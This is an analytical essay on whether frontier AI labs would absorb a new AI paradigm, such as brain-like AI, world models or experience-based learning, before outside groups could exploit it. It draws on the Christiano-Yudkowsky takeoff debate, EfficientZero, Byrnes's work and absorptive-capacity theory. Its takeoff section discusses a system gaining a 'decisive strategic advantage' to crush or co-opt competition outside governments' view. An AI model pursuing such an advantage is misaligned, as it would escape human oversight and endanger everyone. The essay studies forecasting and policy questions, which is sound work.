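# Whether frontier AI labs would absorb a new AI paradigm before outsiders could exploit it

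## What would have to happen for a lab to absorb a new paradigm

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their leading systems are built on large language models (LLMs), which also receive most of the industry's money. Some researchers believe that a small group outside these labs could find a much better way to build AI and leap ahead with little warning. A common reply is that the labs would notice first and then hire or buy the group, or copy its work. To do so, a lab would have to complete four steps in order before the group could exploit its discovery.

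### What the labs build, and what might replace it

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple connected units. A training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections after each mistake. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict text, and often images or audio, from an enormous number of examples. This stage occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an overview of the field for policymakers. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, and training makes similar behaviour more or less likely depending on the answer's score. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Many models now also write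 out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra compute (the calculation a model uses, and the chips that supply it). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the report's estimate.

Here, a paradigm is a basic way of building AI, with its own learning method and relation between compute and ability. A cheaper way to run an LLM would not count. The definition includes the relation between compute and ability because it determines what a lab's chips are worth. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that even two network designs for the same language task improve with compute along different curves. He expects a really different learning method to make today's curves irrelevant.

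Byrnes, a safety researcher, proposes brain-like AI as a candidate. Its learning method would follow the working principles of the human brain. He points to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as evidence that such a method exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Nobody knows how this algorithm works. The published theories disagree, and the simulations built from some of them are only toy models. If someone did work it out, Byrnes guesses, human-level AI could train from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card.

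Researchers can take an interest in the brain without accepting that guess. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), a group of some thirty neuroscientists and engineers, identify three weaknesses of current AI that they doubt larger models alone will fix: clumsiness in the physical world, learning that mostly stops when training ends, and heavy use of energy and data. To address these, they propose a roadmap for the coming decade that includes no sudden jump. But they note that nearly all of the industry's investment is in a single paradigm, and they want alternatives ready whether that paradigm levels off in three years or in fifteen.

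Another proposed route is world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, including in response to an agent's own actions. A system with a world model can plan by trying out several actions internally and picking the best. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues for this approach and regards LLMs as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence (Brown University, 2026). Fei-Fei Li, who founded the start-up World Labs, sorts world models by output in the company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026): renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce the underlying geometry and physics, and planners produce actions. Renderers already sell well, while planners, according to Li, have mostly worked in tightly controlled laboratory set-ups. A lab can therefore learn little from news of an impressive world model until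 it knows which kind it is.

The remaining proposal is closest to what the labs already do. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human-written data is running out as a source of progress and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs, written by human mathematicians over many years, and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They want agents that learn continually over months or years, with rewards that come from the world. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's resting heart rate rather than from an expert's ratings of its advice, as in current practice. They think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation.

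These proposals overlap. Silver and Sutton would give their agents a world model to plan with, and Zador and colleagues liken LeCun's design to the way infants learn. Some proposals are also closer to current practice than others. A lab that already employs hundreds of people on reinforcement learning would presumably find an advance in experience-based learning easier to absorb than a working theory of the cortex.

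### Three kinds of outsider

An outsider here is anyone without a frontier lab's computing power and staff, from a doctoral student to a company with a billion dollars. The two need separate treatment because a lab's options for dealing with them are very different.

Academics and hobbyists have little money and usually publish. Byrnes mainly means this group when he writes about researchers who play with toy models and post their papers and code publicly. Some don't stay in the group for long. Louis Castricato, whom the Associated Press interviewed for ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), decided in his eighth year of studying LLMs that the fundamental research was over. He left Brown University and started a small company that builds video-game worlds.

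Well-funded research start-ups, known as "neolabs", are a newer kind of company. They pursue a new method, have little or no product, and often have founders from the frontier labs. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver launched after leaving Google DeepMind to pursue reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in its first major round (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, 2026). LeCun's company raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). In *The Rise of the NeoLab*, the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, which has an investor's interest in the subject, counts more than 40 such companies and $40 billion raised over three years. One of the larger rounds would cover the cost of a leading LLM, as estimated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But a frontier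 lab pays for many such efforts at once, as well as for the data centres to serve its customers.

A rival company or a state programme may have plenty of money and no wish to sell. China is the main case. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) traces official support for embodied AI, meaning systems that learn as a real or simulated body interacts with its surroundings. Beijing's city government named embodied and brain-like intelligence among "new paths" to general AI in May 2023, and its February 2025 plan aims for some 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion). Not all of this support is for alternatives to LLMs, since a national guideline of November 2023 calls for a robot "brain" based on large AI models, and much of the effort serves manufacturing. But *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the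 Georgetown research centre CSET, found that the Chinese state funds several routes at the same time, including explicitly brain-inspired ones. An American lab can read what Chinese scientists publish, but it can hardly acquire a Chinese government programme.

### Four steps and a deadline

A lab has absorbed a method when it can train its own version and improve on it, whether it gained that ability by hiring, buying, licensing, copying or independent rediscovery. Exploiting a method means turning it into a lasting lead in capability, money or power, so an outsider who has only written a paper has not yet exploited it.

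Before a lab can absorb a new paradigm, someone there has to come across the result, which could take days if the outsider posts it openly and much longer if the outsider keeps quiet.

Then the lab has to decide that the result matters, which may be harder than finding it. Byrnes expects the method that overtakes LLMs to look marginal until very late, much like probabilistic programming today, which has a few benchmark wins, a few niche commercial uses, some enthusiasts, and little attention from anyone else. A lab could read every paper and still dismiss such a method. To act on a decision that the method matters, the lab would have to move people and chips away from LLM work that is visibly succeeding.

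Next, the lab must obtain the method, and how it can do so depends on who the outsider is. If an academic has published the work, the lab may only need to copy it or hire the academic. A start-up can refuse to sell, and its investors may prefer that it refuse. If the outsider is a state programme, the lab can probably only copy the method or rediscover it.

The last step is scaling up. A frontier lab looks strongest here, since it already owns or rents the chips and employs people who know how to run very large training jobs. How much that helps depends on the paradigm. Zador and colleagues say the industry runs on graphics chips that perform dense, synchronised calculation, whereas one of the principles they take from the brain is sparse computation that happens only when something changes. Existing data centres might be poorly suited to such a method. For simulators, the obstacle is data,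 because three-dimensional data with physical annotations is, Li notes, orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. If Byrnes is right, neither obstacle would matter much, because training would take perhaps a couple of weeks on a handful of ordinary AI chips, but an outsider could then do it too.

The time a lab needs for all this is its response time. The outsider's lead time runs from the same starting point, the outsider's first important result, until the outsider can exploit the method. Absorption succeeds if

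time to notice + time to decide + time to obtain + time to scale up < the outsider's lead time.

The sum is a simplification. Steps can overlap, since a few engineers may start reproducing a result while their managers are still arguing about it, which makes the true response time shorter than the sum. There are also several labs, and the response time that matters is the fastest lab's. But a lab that stalls completely at one step gains nothing from being quick at the others. The starting point is also hard to identify, because people may recognise the first important result only in hindsight. If the outsider kept that result private, the months of secrecy count towards the time to notice.

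The outsider also has to scale up the method. If that takes a great deal of compute, the outsider must first raise money and rent chips, which lengthens its lead time. The less compute the method needs, the shorter the lead time and the smaller the lab's main advantage. Much of the disagreement about sudden advances is about how much compute a new method would need.

### How it could end

There are four possible outcomes.

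1. The outsider gets ahead and stays ahead. It exploits the method before any frontier lab has a scaled-up version of its own.
2. The outsider grows into a frontier lab. It uses its head start to gather money, staff and chips, and joins the leading companies without displacing them.
3. The labs absorb the method, and the outsider ends up as part of a lab, as a supplier, or as a footnote.
4. The method fails at scale. It works on small problems and then stops improving, or costs too much, or turns out to do nothing that LLMs do not do better.

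The response-time test separates the first outcome from the other two but doesn't distinguish between those two, because a lab may master a method in time and still fail to stop the inventor from becoming its equal. Anthropic shows that a newcomer can become an established lab's equal. Former OpenAI executives founded it, and by late 2025 it was projecting an annualized revenue run rate of $9 billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). But Anthropic did this with LLMs, so its rise is evidence about how companies grow rather than about new paradigms.

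Real cases do not always stay in one category. Reinforcement learning produced superhuman players of chess and Go in the 2010s, but as Silver and Sutton recount, agents of that kind never moved from closed games to open-ended problems, and the field largely dropped the approach in favour of LLMs. An observer around 2020 might have recorded a failure at scale, yet a few years later the labs were using reinforcement learning to refine LLMs. A company other than a frontier lab can also absorb a start-up, so that the start-up no longer controls its method independently but no frontier lab has obtained it. In September 2026, for example, World Labs announced in its *Research & Insights* pages that it was joining AMD, a chip maker.

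People who worry about sudden advances care whether labs or outsiders would exploit a new paradigm first because of what that implies for takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Byrnes thinks a new paradigm could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence within two years, possibly within one training run, and before anyone had put it into a product. He disagrees with Paul Christiano, and in part with Eliezer Yudkowsky, about how takeoff would go. The resulting system might hold what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to crush or co-opt all competition. If an outsider reached that point first, governments watching the large companies and their data centres would be watching the wrong places. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known.

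If the labs absorbed the method, it would at least be in the hands of a few large companies that governments already know, and the months of hiring, copying and scaling might give outsiders and officials some warning. But this would not make the transition gradual, because a lab with a large stock of chips could push a method that needs little compute further and faster than its inventor could. Byrnes's argument about decisive advantage also applies to the first such system wherever it appears.

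## The efficient-market argument and the case against it

People who expect the labs to absorb a new paradigm often start from the efficient-market argument, named after a theory about share prices. It holds that large, easy gains do not go unused for long when much money is at stake and many capable people are searching. People use it to support two claims. The discovery claim is that if a far better way to build AI existed, someone would have found it already. The absorption claim is that if an outsider did find one, the labs would soon take it over. Most of the published debate is about discovery.

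### Christiano's argument

The best-known version comes from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was asking whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability) would come from a breakthrough within a small group or from a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. He thinks the gradual path more likely. His reasoning, together with what he added in debates in 2021, has four premises:

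1. For most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to make than the good one.
2. If many people are trying, and the worse version is nearly as useful, someone will make the worse version first.
3. If an area is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working in it.
4. Where many people work and progress has been steady, most of the progress does not come in giant jumps.

If all this holds, a small group will seldom leap far ahead in something as valuable as AGI. Christiano illustrates this with funding in a passage that he and Yudkowsky debated in September 2021. If a company can raise some amount to train a system that could take over the world, he says, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much for a system that would merely transform the world, and to collect six months of absurd profits. He also expects the world economy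 to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

In a later discussion with Yudkowsky, in November 2021, Christiano described the premises about money and jumps as claims about what is typically true. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

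The premises also barely apply to areas where few people work. DeepMind's AlphaGo made a large jump in computer Go, and Christiano, in an exchange with Cotra and Yudkowsky, attributed such rapid progress to how little anyone had invested in the game before. By contrast, he told Yudkowsky that he expects whatever leads to AGI to already have more work behind it than language models had in 2021, because speculative money will arrive well before profits do.

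LLMs now fit that description easily. Whether their possible replacements do depends on how broadly one defines the area. AI research as a whole is crowded, but Zador and colleagues observe that nearly all of the industry's investment is in one paradigm. A group working on a theory of the cortex has far fewer competitors than a group working on coding assistants, even though both could say they are working towards AGI. Christiano's argument is strong if only AI as a whole needs to be crowded, but much weaker if each approach does.

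### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, accepts that precursors exist but denies that their value rises in step with their technical completeness. He told Christiano that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, but that earlier nuclear systems had produced little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew just as well at a fifth of the speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, a slightly worse AI may well precede the dangerous one, but it may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. If it doesn't, investors have nothing to price until the last insight is in place.

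Alexander illustrates how smooth progress can look sudden with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. A lab that judged the system by its usefulness would have seen little reason to buy it until that final year.

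In the November discussion, Yudkowsky gave the example of an investor in running speed. As recently as a thousand years ago, the fastest animals were not human, so an investor comparing species would have put money into better muscles and tendons for cheetahs. The investor might have envied falcons but would have seen nothing in humans worth copying. Human intelligence produced faster machines only after a great deal of it had built up. Christiano thought the analogy left out an important fact, which is that humans are also very good at breeding animals. He thought the relevant question was whether early forms of AGI would help the people now improving robots or other products. If so, those people would have a reason to pay attention long before AGI could beat every specialised system.

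The two also disagreed about what evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky takes the enormous consequences of the small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that one more design change can make a system far more capable. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness. Alexander compares evolution to a company that forgot to have a sales department. Its sales would leap when it opened one, but a company that cared about profit would already have had one. Christiano's reply is fair as long as developers are exploring the right approaches, but the labs mostly pursue usefulness by improving LLMs.

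Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed machine translation, a more ordinary case. Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worked on it worldwide, most of them applying known techniques to new languages or making tiny changes to get a publication. He suspected that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already understood enough to translate very well if someone could find a way to use that understanding, and he thought people could go on missing such things indefinitely. Christiano expected a more routine advance, probably from Google, made by training a large language model and refining it on translations. He also asked why Yudkowsky would give an upset from nowhere about a 50% chance in transformative AI but less than 10% in translation. Yudkowsky didn't think this was where they really disagreed. LLMs have since become very good translators, which is consistent with both Yudkowsky's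 hunch about GPT-3 and Christiano's expectation that large companies would get there by training large models.

### EfficientZero

Earlier in the same discussion, Yudkowsky brought up a result that looked like a test. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an AI system 100,000 steps of experience with each of a set of old video games. This is about two hours of play, roughly as much practice as the human players in the comparison had. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that EfficientZero, a reinforcement-learning system built on DeepMind's MuZero, averaged 194.3% of human performance across the games, with a median of 109.0%. The explainer *EfficientZero* gives the median as 116% and puts the previous best at about 41%.

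MuZero learns a model of a game and plans by searching through possible moves. Beth Barnes, who joined the discussion between Christiano and Yudkowsky, singled out one of the changes EfficientZero made to it. Earlier systems of this type trained their internal model only on rewards and a few similar signals, which carry little information. EfficientZero also compared the state its model predicted with the state that actually followed, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step. Barnes thought this change was very obvious. Researchers had been talking about it around 2018, and she was confused that DeepMind had not already tried it.

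Yudkowsky thought that the EfficientZero result, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. He considered this line of research the closest to AGI, and although DeepMind had put substantial effort into it, a follow-up paper had beaten DeepMind's system by a wide margin. EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best, but Yudkowsky wanted to know how much more experience the older system would need to match them. The writer Gwern guessed about four times as much.

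Christiano was not convinced. As far as he could tell, MuZero had not aimed at learning from tiny amounts of data, and it had not held the record on this benchmark even when it came out. The record belonged to SPR, a method published in 2020 by a much smaller academic group. Because SPR was better at prediction and MuZero was better at planning, he thought that simply combining them would have beaten the record by a good margin. Academics had probably not done so because MuZero was hard to reimplement. By his rough figures, the field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next, and fourfold again with EfficientZero, which he did not find astonishing for a benchmark that few people had worked on.

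He also described what would have counted against his view. If DeepMind had put in at least as much effort as EfficientZero's developers and made no significant progress, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of a big improvement. He would have been really surprised if the paper had proved crucial to getting robots to work, since much larger and better-funded teams were trying to do that.

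Richard Ngo, another participant, objected that DeepMind regarded efficient learning and Atari games as steps towards AGI. By Christiano's reasoning, it should therefore have been working on this. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that DeepMind found the benchmark as uninteresting as he did. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind but was only speculating, suggested that the change might hurt performance in board games and that the company might want one algorithm for everything. None of them established how hard DeepMind had tried, which matters for the discovery claim because outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has tried an idea and failed or never tried it.

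Yudkowsky then changed his argument. If the jump was possible only because hardly anyone had worked on the problem for two years, he said, the research that finally leads to AGI might be just as neglected. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening, and estimated that the EfficientZero benchmark was at least a thousand times as neglected as anything close to transformative AI would be. Yudkowsky replied that if neglect was a reason to discount the jump, Christiano couldn't cite smooth progress on other unprofitable benchmarks as evidence for his view either.

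So EfficientZero is weak evidence about crowded fields, but better evidence for the narrower claim that a frontier lab can publish a method and leave a fairly cheap improvement for others to make.

### A learning method that exists and that nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes's main counterexample to the discovery claim is the human cortex. The cortex certainly has a learning method, but researchers have not worked it out despite spending decades and billions of dollars trying. Byrnes also thinks the method must be fairly simple, because the instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a rather small genome. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and humans went on to invent farming, science and computers without any change in their brain design.

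This is enough to refute the discovery claim in its strict form. It doesn't settle how useful the cortex's method would be on computer chips, or whether it would outperform LLMs by much. One commenter under Byrnes's post suspects that AI researchers have already found something equivalent without recognising it. He cites Beren Millidge, whom he describes as more knowledgeable about neuroscience, as believing that machine learning has basically worked out many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter adds that several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, match its performance but don't substantially exceed it, which suggests to him that most gains come from scale. Another commenter points out that neuroscience is an old field, so its decades of failure may mean that the answer is still a long way off.

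Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rather rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably the nuclear chain reaction, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which is thickest where the player tends to hit the ball. He adds Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which cleared up decades of confusion and looks simple in hindsight.

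The bat and suitcase examples come from industries that are small compared with AI, and Christiano's argument allows for surprises in small industries. The nuclear chain reaction is closer to AI in importance, but physicists could not have built one much earlier because they lacked the underlying physics. Byrnes accepts this and replies that AI researchers may also be missing some piece of understanding. The bat and the suitcase do show that an idea can take a long time to discover and still be easy to absorb, since any competing manufacturer could copy either product by looking at one.

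### The Riemann hypothesis

Byrnes's other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It had carried a $1 million prize since 2000, but nobody had proved it when Byrnes was writing in June 2025. He asked why the money and the glory had not been enough, and guessed that the problem was just hard. He added that the proof might still turn out to be simple, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to find.

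This is a fair reply to the simplest form of the discovery claim. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for well over a century, with fame and later money on offer, and their failure to find one by 2025 did not show that none existed.

Byrnes imagined a critic saying that the hypothesis would surely have been resolved if companies had put billions of dollars into it, as they had into AI. He answered that this was possible but not certain. The critic has a point, since $1 million is tiny compared with what the labs spend, and Christiano's argument is about areas where the rewards are large. Byrnes also expected LLMs to remain helpful research tools, like code libraries or search engines, and not to find the next paradigm more or less by themselves. If he is wrong and AI can search for new learning methods itself, a frontier lab can run more of that search than anyone else, though an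 outsider can rent a leading model too.

The two searches also differ in how easily a result can be checked. Mathematicians know exactly what a proof has to establish and can check a finished one step by step. Nobody has a comparable test for a new learning method. A method may do badly in small experiments for reasons unrelated to its potential, and the only convincing check may be to scale it up.

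### Would early versions join the existing trends?

In the first long comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, says he thinks Byrnes has answered a weak form of the gradualist argument. Greenblatt is willing to suppose that a much better paradigm exists. But he expects people to find an incomplete version first and combine it with LLMs, so that it becomes part of existing trends in AI progress, perhaps speeding them up. He also expects the paradigm to become useful first on very large computers. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

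He argues that a simple core would not change this. LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and they still took many years of work to reach their present level. Nearly every paradigm also allows some mix of imitation and reinforcement learning. Even if the brain makes little use of imitation, developers could add a huge amount of it to a brain-like system to get useful results sooner. He uses Go as a rough guide to the gap between human and superhuman ability, estimating that a system like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game player, needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

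Another commenter supports him by arguing that evolution could only have built the brain through small changes that each brought some benefit. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 innovations, a few of them should already be useful. A further commenter is less sure that this helps. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Researchers who copy the brain might be in the same position.

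Byrnes doubts that anyone could graft pieces of the brain's method onto an LLM. He regards the cortex as the essential part, and says LLM researchers already know the other ingredients he can name, such as feedback loops and several standard kinds of learning, and use them where they help. He also thinks an LLM's imitative training would get in the way. A person who hears a puzzling remark says "huh?" and tries to understand it, whereas an LLM in training learns to produce the same remark in the same context. A mixture might therefore do no better than an LLM. He suggests that LLMs compare to the new paradigm as older Go programs did to AlphaGo. Greenblatt answers that, on this analogy, LLMs would automate a large share of human work before the new paradigm overtook the best humans. Overtaking them would require vast computing resources over a year or two, unlike a sudden leap in a basement.

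Reinforcement learning offers some support for Greenblatt's view, since it was once a separate route to AI and the labs now use it to refine LLMs. World models might be absorbed in the same way, since an agent could use an LLM for language and a world model for planning. Brain-like AI is the hardest case to judge, because nobody knows enough about the method to say what it could be combined with.

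An outsider's chances depend heavily on whether a new method is first useful as an addition to an LLM. If it is, the labs already have the best LLMs to combine it with, and they can test the combination on benchmarks they already use. If Byrnes is right that the method is worth nothing until it is nearly complete, the labs would lack that advantage and would get no early warning from their benchmarks.

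### What the comparison with finance is worth

The efficient-market hypothesis, as the economist Eugene Fama stated it in 1970, holds that share prices fully reflect the available information. If shares are worth more than they cost, informed traders buy them until the price has risen and the easy profit is gone. An ordinary investor can then assume that the price is about right without studying the company.

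This leads to a paradox, which Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz set out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Information costs money to gather. If prices reflected all of it, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who only looked at the price, so nobody would pay for research and prices would have no information to reflect. They concluded that prices can reflect information only in part, leaving just enough profit to reward the people who gather it. The discovery claim has the same problem, because if every researcher assumes that someone else has already checked an idea, nobody checks it and the assumption is false.

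Suppose an unusual idea has a 2% chance of producing a method worth $2 billion, and a proper test costs $10 million. The expected reward is $40 million, four times the cost, so the idea should not stay untested for long. If several groups test it and would share the reward equally, four groups would break even on average, and a fifth would lose money.

Now suppose there are 300 ideas, each with a one in 300 chance of working. Testing one still costs $10 million, but the expected reward is only about $6.7 million, so no investor who cares only about profit would test any. Yet if the chances are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one would work. A $2 billion method can stay undiscovered even though everybody behaves sensibly, because nobody knows which idea it is. If the cost of a test then falls to $5 million, all 300 become worth trying. Something like this may be happening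 in AI. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that a training run using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and expected this to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

AI research also lacks several things that make share prices informative, including a public price for ideas. A lab manager who wants to know what informed people think of a new theory of the cortex has no price to check. The valuations of research start-ups come closest, but a few investors set them in private, months or years apart. They reflect the founders and staff as well as the idea, and the sums that David Silver and Yann LeCun raised presumably owe something to their reputations.

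It is also hard to bet against a bad idea. A trader can short a share that seems too expensive, but someone who thinks world models are overrated can only decline to invest, so the most enthusiastic backers set the price. A person convinced that LLMs are a dead end could bet against a listed chip maker, but that bet would also depend on interest rates, export rules and demand for chips from every other kind of AI. Even Christiano and Yudkowsky, who were both willing to make predictions, had trouble naming a future event on which they clearly disagreed.

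Feedback is also slower in AI than in the stock market. Shares trade every day, and listed companies publish results several times a year, so a bad judgement soon costs money. In AI, an unpopular approach can look wrong for decades. Byrnes notes that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was a backwater as recently as 2012. Someone who backed it in the 1990s would have waited many years to be proved right.

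Feedback is much better for methods that can be shown to work within months. Researchers publish benchmark scores and often their code, and others notice when a change makes an LLM cheaper or more accurate. The efficient-market argument is therefore quite convincing for improvements close to current practice, but least convincing for a method that does worse than LLMs through most of its development, the kind Byrnes worries about.

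### From discovery to absorption

These arguments don't settle whether the labs would take over a new paradigm once somebody had found it. Byrnes's point about the cortex doesn't help answer that, since a method that nobody has found may still be easy to copy. His case against absorption rests on his guesses that the new method would need very little compute and very little further work. The comparison with share prices doesn't help much either, because a trader can buy an underpriced share in seconds without understanding how the company makes its products, while a lab has to recognise the method, get hold of it and learn to run it at scale. Competition gives the lab a motive to do these things, but it may not do them in time.

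Christiano argued to Yudkowsky that people who see a large opportunity can pool their money and hire many staff, and that such large coalitions systematically beat small ones. He also guessed that a year of software progress was worth about a doubling of hardware, so even a group with better software would need a lot of chips to compete. But he allowed that inventors could claim a large share of the money and influence if adding people does not speed up innovation and some groups are much further ahead in software than others. Yudkowsky objected that small teams often beat large corporations in the software industry between 1980 and 2000. He thinks this has since become rarer, mainly because of regulation, whereas Christiano's argument would suggest the cost of hardware as a natural explanation in the case of AI.

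Yudkowsky seems willing to accept that large companies would absorb an outsider's discovery if it led to an ordinary product. In his translation example, he imagined a company that sells an excellent translator for a while, until others steal its ideas or Google acquires it. With AGI, he worries that the period in which the outsider is merely selling a better product may be very short or never occur.

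The discovery and absorption claims can conflict. Testing the earlier idea, which has a 2% chance of producing a $2 billion method, costs $10 million. If the labs copied a success so fast that the inventor kept only a fifth of its value, the inventor's expected reward would fall from $40 million to $8 million, less than the cost of the test. If the labs instead bought successful inventors for half the value of their methods, the expected reward would be $20 million, and outsiders would have good reason to keep searching. Academics might search in either case, since they often work for credit and publish anyway. But the more certain it is that the labs will copy a new method without paying, the less reason anyone who needs a profit has to look for one, and the weaker the grounds for assuming that someone already has.

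## The alternative research that frontier labs already run

Before a lab can copy or buy an outsider's method, it needs people who can understand it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Cohen and Levinthal defined the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, which it usually learns by doing its own research. If they are right, a frontier lab's chance of absorbing a new paradigm depends a good deal on which subjects besides LLMs its staff were already working on.

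### Why a firm needs its own research to use other people's

Cohen and Levinthal begin with how individuals learn. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood the concepts. People learn most easily when new material connects to something they know, so learning is hardest in unfamiliar fields and expertise changes only gradually.

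An expert in a firm can follow outside work and translate it for colleagues, but the colleagues need some background of their own to use it. Cohen and Levinthal think many people in the firm should be exposed to outside work when a field is changing fast and nobody knows where in the firm an outside idea will be useful. They also warn that colleagues who all know the same things communicate easily but may ignore or resist ideas from elsewhere.

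Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to interpret early signs of progress there, so it has no reason to change its low opinion of the field. If it notices later, catching up is harder because it has missed the steps in between. Each decision to stay out can be reasonable when the firm makes it. Some calculator manufacturers left the business when calculators went from electromechanical to electronic parts. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could avoid lockout just by hiring people or acquiring companies, since newcomers need time to learn its particular needs and routines.

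This gives a company a reason to pay for basic research even if most of the findings become public. The research may never produce a product, but it can help the company follow quickly, as a "fast second," when a competitor makes a major advance. The common reply that frontier AI labs would absorb a new paradigm before outsiders could exploit it assumes that the labs could follow this quickly.

The evidence for the theory is indirect. Cohen and Levinthal used data on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing from 1975 to 1977, and a survey in which research managers rated how relevant various sciences were to their industry. If firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where there is a lot to learn and learning is difficult. Basic science should therefore raise spending more than applied science, because it is rarely aimed at a particular firm's needs and so is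 harder to learn from. As predicted, each extra point of relevance on a seven-point scale went with about 0.19 percentage points more research spending as a share of sales for a basic science, and 0.08 points less for an applied one. Computer science, though applied, looked more like a basic science, perhaps because it moves so fast that firms need extra staff to keep up.

They also found that chemical and electrical equipment firms did more research where more knowledge leaked to competitors, although this result was weaker under one of their statistical methods. The easy copying that puts off a profit-seeking outsider may therefore encourage large firms to do the research that lets them copy.

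All this shows that firms spend money as if learning mattered. The study did not follow individual discoveries to see whether firms with relevant research recognised them sooner, which is the main thing we want to know about AI labs. The idea is still plausible, and it suggests looking at what each lab's researchers work on.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the best-documented range of alternative research, much of which grew out of games. When it introduced the world model Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) explained that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had held back more general agents. A model that generates environments would remove that shortage.

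Genie 4, the current version, creates scenes with sound that users can move through and change while they watch. Selected testers received it in late October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Three weeks later, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* credits about 90 core contributors and dozens more from partner teams, but doesn't show how many of them work on world models full-time. Sessions last only a few minutes, objects can drift or change, and interactions between several independent agents remain difficult to model.

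So far, the main models seem to have helped Genie more than Genie has helped them. Gemini Omni keeps Genie 4's scenes realistic, and other Gemini models interpret prompts and plan events. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and passes each step as a caption to Genie 4, which simulates it. Genie would help the main models through agents that learn inside its generated worlds. DeepMind used Genie 3 to test SIMA, an agent that carries out tasks in virtual worlds, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds*. But DeepMind lists teaching such agents new skills among Genie 4's future applications, and there is no public evidence that training in Genie's worlds has improved Gemini.

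Reinforcement learning has gone much further into the main models. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language. It isn't clear how much of AlphaProof's method went into Gemini, but a general model could now do work that had recently needed specialised systems.

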